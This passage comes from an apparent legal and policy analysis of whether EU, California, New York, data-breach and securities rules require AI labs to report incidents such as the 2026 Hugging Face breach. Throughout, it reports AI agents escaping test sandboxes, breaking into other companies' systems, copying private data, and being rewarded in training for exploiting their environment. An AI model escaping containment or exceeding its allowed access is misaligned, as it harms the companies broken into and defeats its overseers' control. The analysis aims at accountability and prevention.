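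Constantin suggests that the EU AI Act's reporting duty may not cover the main model behind the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says this was an internal research model that it never sold. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

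The Act's preamble seems to cover accidents before release, but it can't create a duty that the articles leave out. In the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, a provider should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A recital only helps courts to interpret a law, and "development" here could mean just the further development of a model already on sale.

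A better argument for applying Article 55 is that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, also copied private data during the breach. If Sol was on the European market by then, the exclusion for unreleased models might not cover that part of the breach.

The breach would still have to count as a serious incident. Hugging Face isn't obviously critical infrastructure, and nobody was hurt. The private data is a stronger basis for calling the breach serious, because the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right. The damage to property is also a stronger basis, since Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. OpenAI could reply that little of the data was personal and that the rebuilding was a precaution. The European reporting duty is more likely than California's to cover the breach, but neither is certain to.

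The EU's code of practice, which labs can follow to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that the code's reporting commitments apply throughout a model's entire life, not only at deployment. Signatories, which include OpenAI, have five days to make an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. But the code is voluntary, and it is unclear whether it can extend to a model that the Act excludes.

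KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach. It is unclear from this whether OpenAI told the AI Office.

### Data-breach and securities law

Ordinary data-breach laws are stricter about deadlines, but they require whoever holds the data to report the breach. California requires a business to notify residents when an unauthorised person acquires their unencrypted personal information, and since January 2026 the deadline has been 30 days from discovery. EU law generally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach to a data-protection regulator.

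These rules can apply when someone breaks into a lab, but many thefts fall outside them. California's rule covers names and email addresses only when they are taken together with something more sensitive, such as a Social Security number or a password. It probably didn't require OpenAI to send its notices about the Mixpanel theft, since the thief took no passwords.

When a lab's model breaks into a company's systems, the company has the duty to warn its customers because it holds the data. It can't warn them if it hasn't noticed the break-in, as happened with two of the companies in Anthropic's July cases. A rule requiring labs to warn affected companies promptly would make existing data-breach laws work better, and it would be simpler to apply than a test of catastrophic risk.

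Since its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic has also had to follow the rules on disclosing cybersecurity incidents that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023. A listed company must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The US attorney general can postpone disclosure for reasons of national security or public safety.

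The rules cover incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information in them. They would apply to another intrusion like Cathedral's if it was serious enough to matter to investors. They are a poor fit for cases where a model breaks into someone else's systems. Anthropic might still have to mention a costly break-in of that kind in another part of its filings, for example as a legal risk, but the four-day deadline wouldn't necessarily apply.

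The rules are also limited by company size, since a break-in that would ruin a small software company could be immaterial to a lab worth more than a trillion dollars. Google's parent, Alphabet, was already subject to these rules in 2026, yet Google didn't tell the public about the Gemini break-ins until September. Securities law will probably require Anthropic to disclose a theft of its model weights, which would plainly matter to investors, but not most of the incidents that worry outside security researchers.

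### What officials have received and what they are demanding

The public can't tell whether any lab has filed a critical safety incident report. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential channel for filing them, and the state's first summary, due from January 2027, will be anonymised. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the summer's break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta triggered SB 53. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing. A count of zero in the January summary would tell us little, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident excludes most of the incidents in 2026.

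In August, attorneys general from 15 states wrote to OpenAI to demand transparency about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They also told the company to preserve its documents.

One of them, Alabama, went further and issued a subpoena on 20 August. Attorney General Steve Marshall accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). That overstates the case, because OpenAI had a sandbox and some monitoring, though both failed. The subpoena is 17 pages long and makes 16 requests, with a deadline of 14 September, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The subpoena relies on the state's law against deceptive trade practices and cites no data-breach statute.

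The subpoena can demand far more than the few facts in an SB 53 report. Its eighth request seeks the names of all staff who have ever voiced safety worries about a model test. The answer could identify the two employees who reportedly warned executives about monitoring months before the breach. But the request could also discourage others from raising concerns in writing, if doing so puts their names in a state's investigation file. Investigators would get most of the benefit, with less risk to staff, if they asked for the warnings first and for names only where they need a witness.

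California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. His office approved the company's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments. One was an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. If OpenAI failed to keep those commitments, Bonta may have a case against it even though the breach wasn't reportable under SB 53.

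### Changes since the breach

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. In September it called for mandatory national safety requirements, including testing standards, independent audits and incident reporting. It also dropped its opposition to four California bills. Newsom signed two of them the next day, creating a state framework for independent AI audits.

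Illinois had already made audits compulsory. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor might find an incident that a lab missed or kept quiet about. But the audit mainly checks whether the lab followed its own published policy, so a lab with an insecure sandbox could pass if its policy said little about sandboxes.

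Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law. In September, senators began drafting a bill that would require frontier developers to design their products to minimise catastrophic risks and to submit to federal assessments. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the stage of training he blames for the breach. His proposal addresses the cause more directly than most, since OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

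Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law requiring companies to publish agent traces, the records of what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Traces would show details missing from summaries, such as whether OpenAI's prompt included an instruction to leave other systems alone. Publishing them in full would be risky because they can contain working attacks, stolen passwords and the victim's data. Companies could avoid most of these problems by giving the full traces to the victim and a regulator, and publishing the prompt with a redacted selection of the traces.

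### Objections to mandatory reporting

A duty to report what a lab finds can give it a reason not to look. California's deadline starts when a lab discovers an incident, so a lab that never searches its old records never triggers it. SB 53 also requires a regular summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a lab that assesses less has less to report. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this risk and suggest setting minimum requirements for the assessments themselves, so that skipping them is also a violation. A similar rule for incidents could require labs to search the records of every cyber evaluation for unexpected internet access. Anthropic completed a search of this kind within days.

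Arnold and Llerena would also let labs submit some reports anonymously or in aggregate, and would replace many urgent reports with periodic ones. Labs would then risk less by reporting honestly, but anonymity works poorly for break-ins, because the victim needs to know whose model was responsible. It works better for near misses, such as an agent that reached the internet and did nothing there.

Another complaint, that safety rules protect the largest companies from competition, is weak when applied to incident reports. A short statement takes little work to write, and the fines apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that a tougher SB 53 would give OpenAI a "regulatory moat", and other critics have made the same argument about audits and embedded inspectors. Audits are much more expensive than incident reports, though Illinois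 also limits them to large developers.

Open-weight developers can't see what happens when their models run on other people's machines. They can still report incidents in their own training and testing, where most of the break-ins of 2026 happened. A law could limit their reporting duty to incidents they know about or could reasonably have detected.

Companies also complain about facing a different law in each state. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York's 72-hour deadline creates another unique state standard. The differences in incident reporting are manageable, since the three states share a definition of an incident and a lab that meets the 72-hour deadline will also meet California's. All three laws also let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead, once state officials have approved it.

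The most serious objection to reporting rules is that they don't fix the engineering faults that cause incidents. A report to an emergency office wouldn't have closed the connection in Irregular's sandbox or patched OpenAI's package server. Laws that focus on catastrophic harm may also lead a lab to concentrate on whether an incident meets the legal definition when it needs to fix its network.

Arnold and Llerena want incident reports to cover how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the models had, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how long detection took. They also want officials to pass on warnings to companies with the same weakness. Four labs used the same contractor and had the same fault, so a quick warning from the first lab to find it could have protected the others.

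New York may be able to require such details without a new law. The RAISE Act lets its new office write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. It is less clear whether the office can use that power to collect reports on break-ins that don't meet the definition of a critical safety incident.
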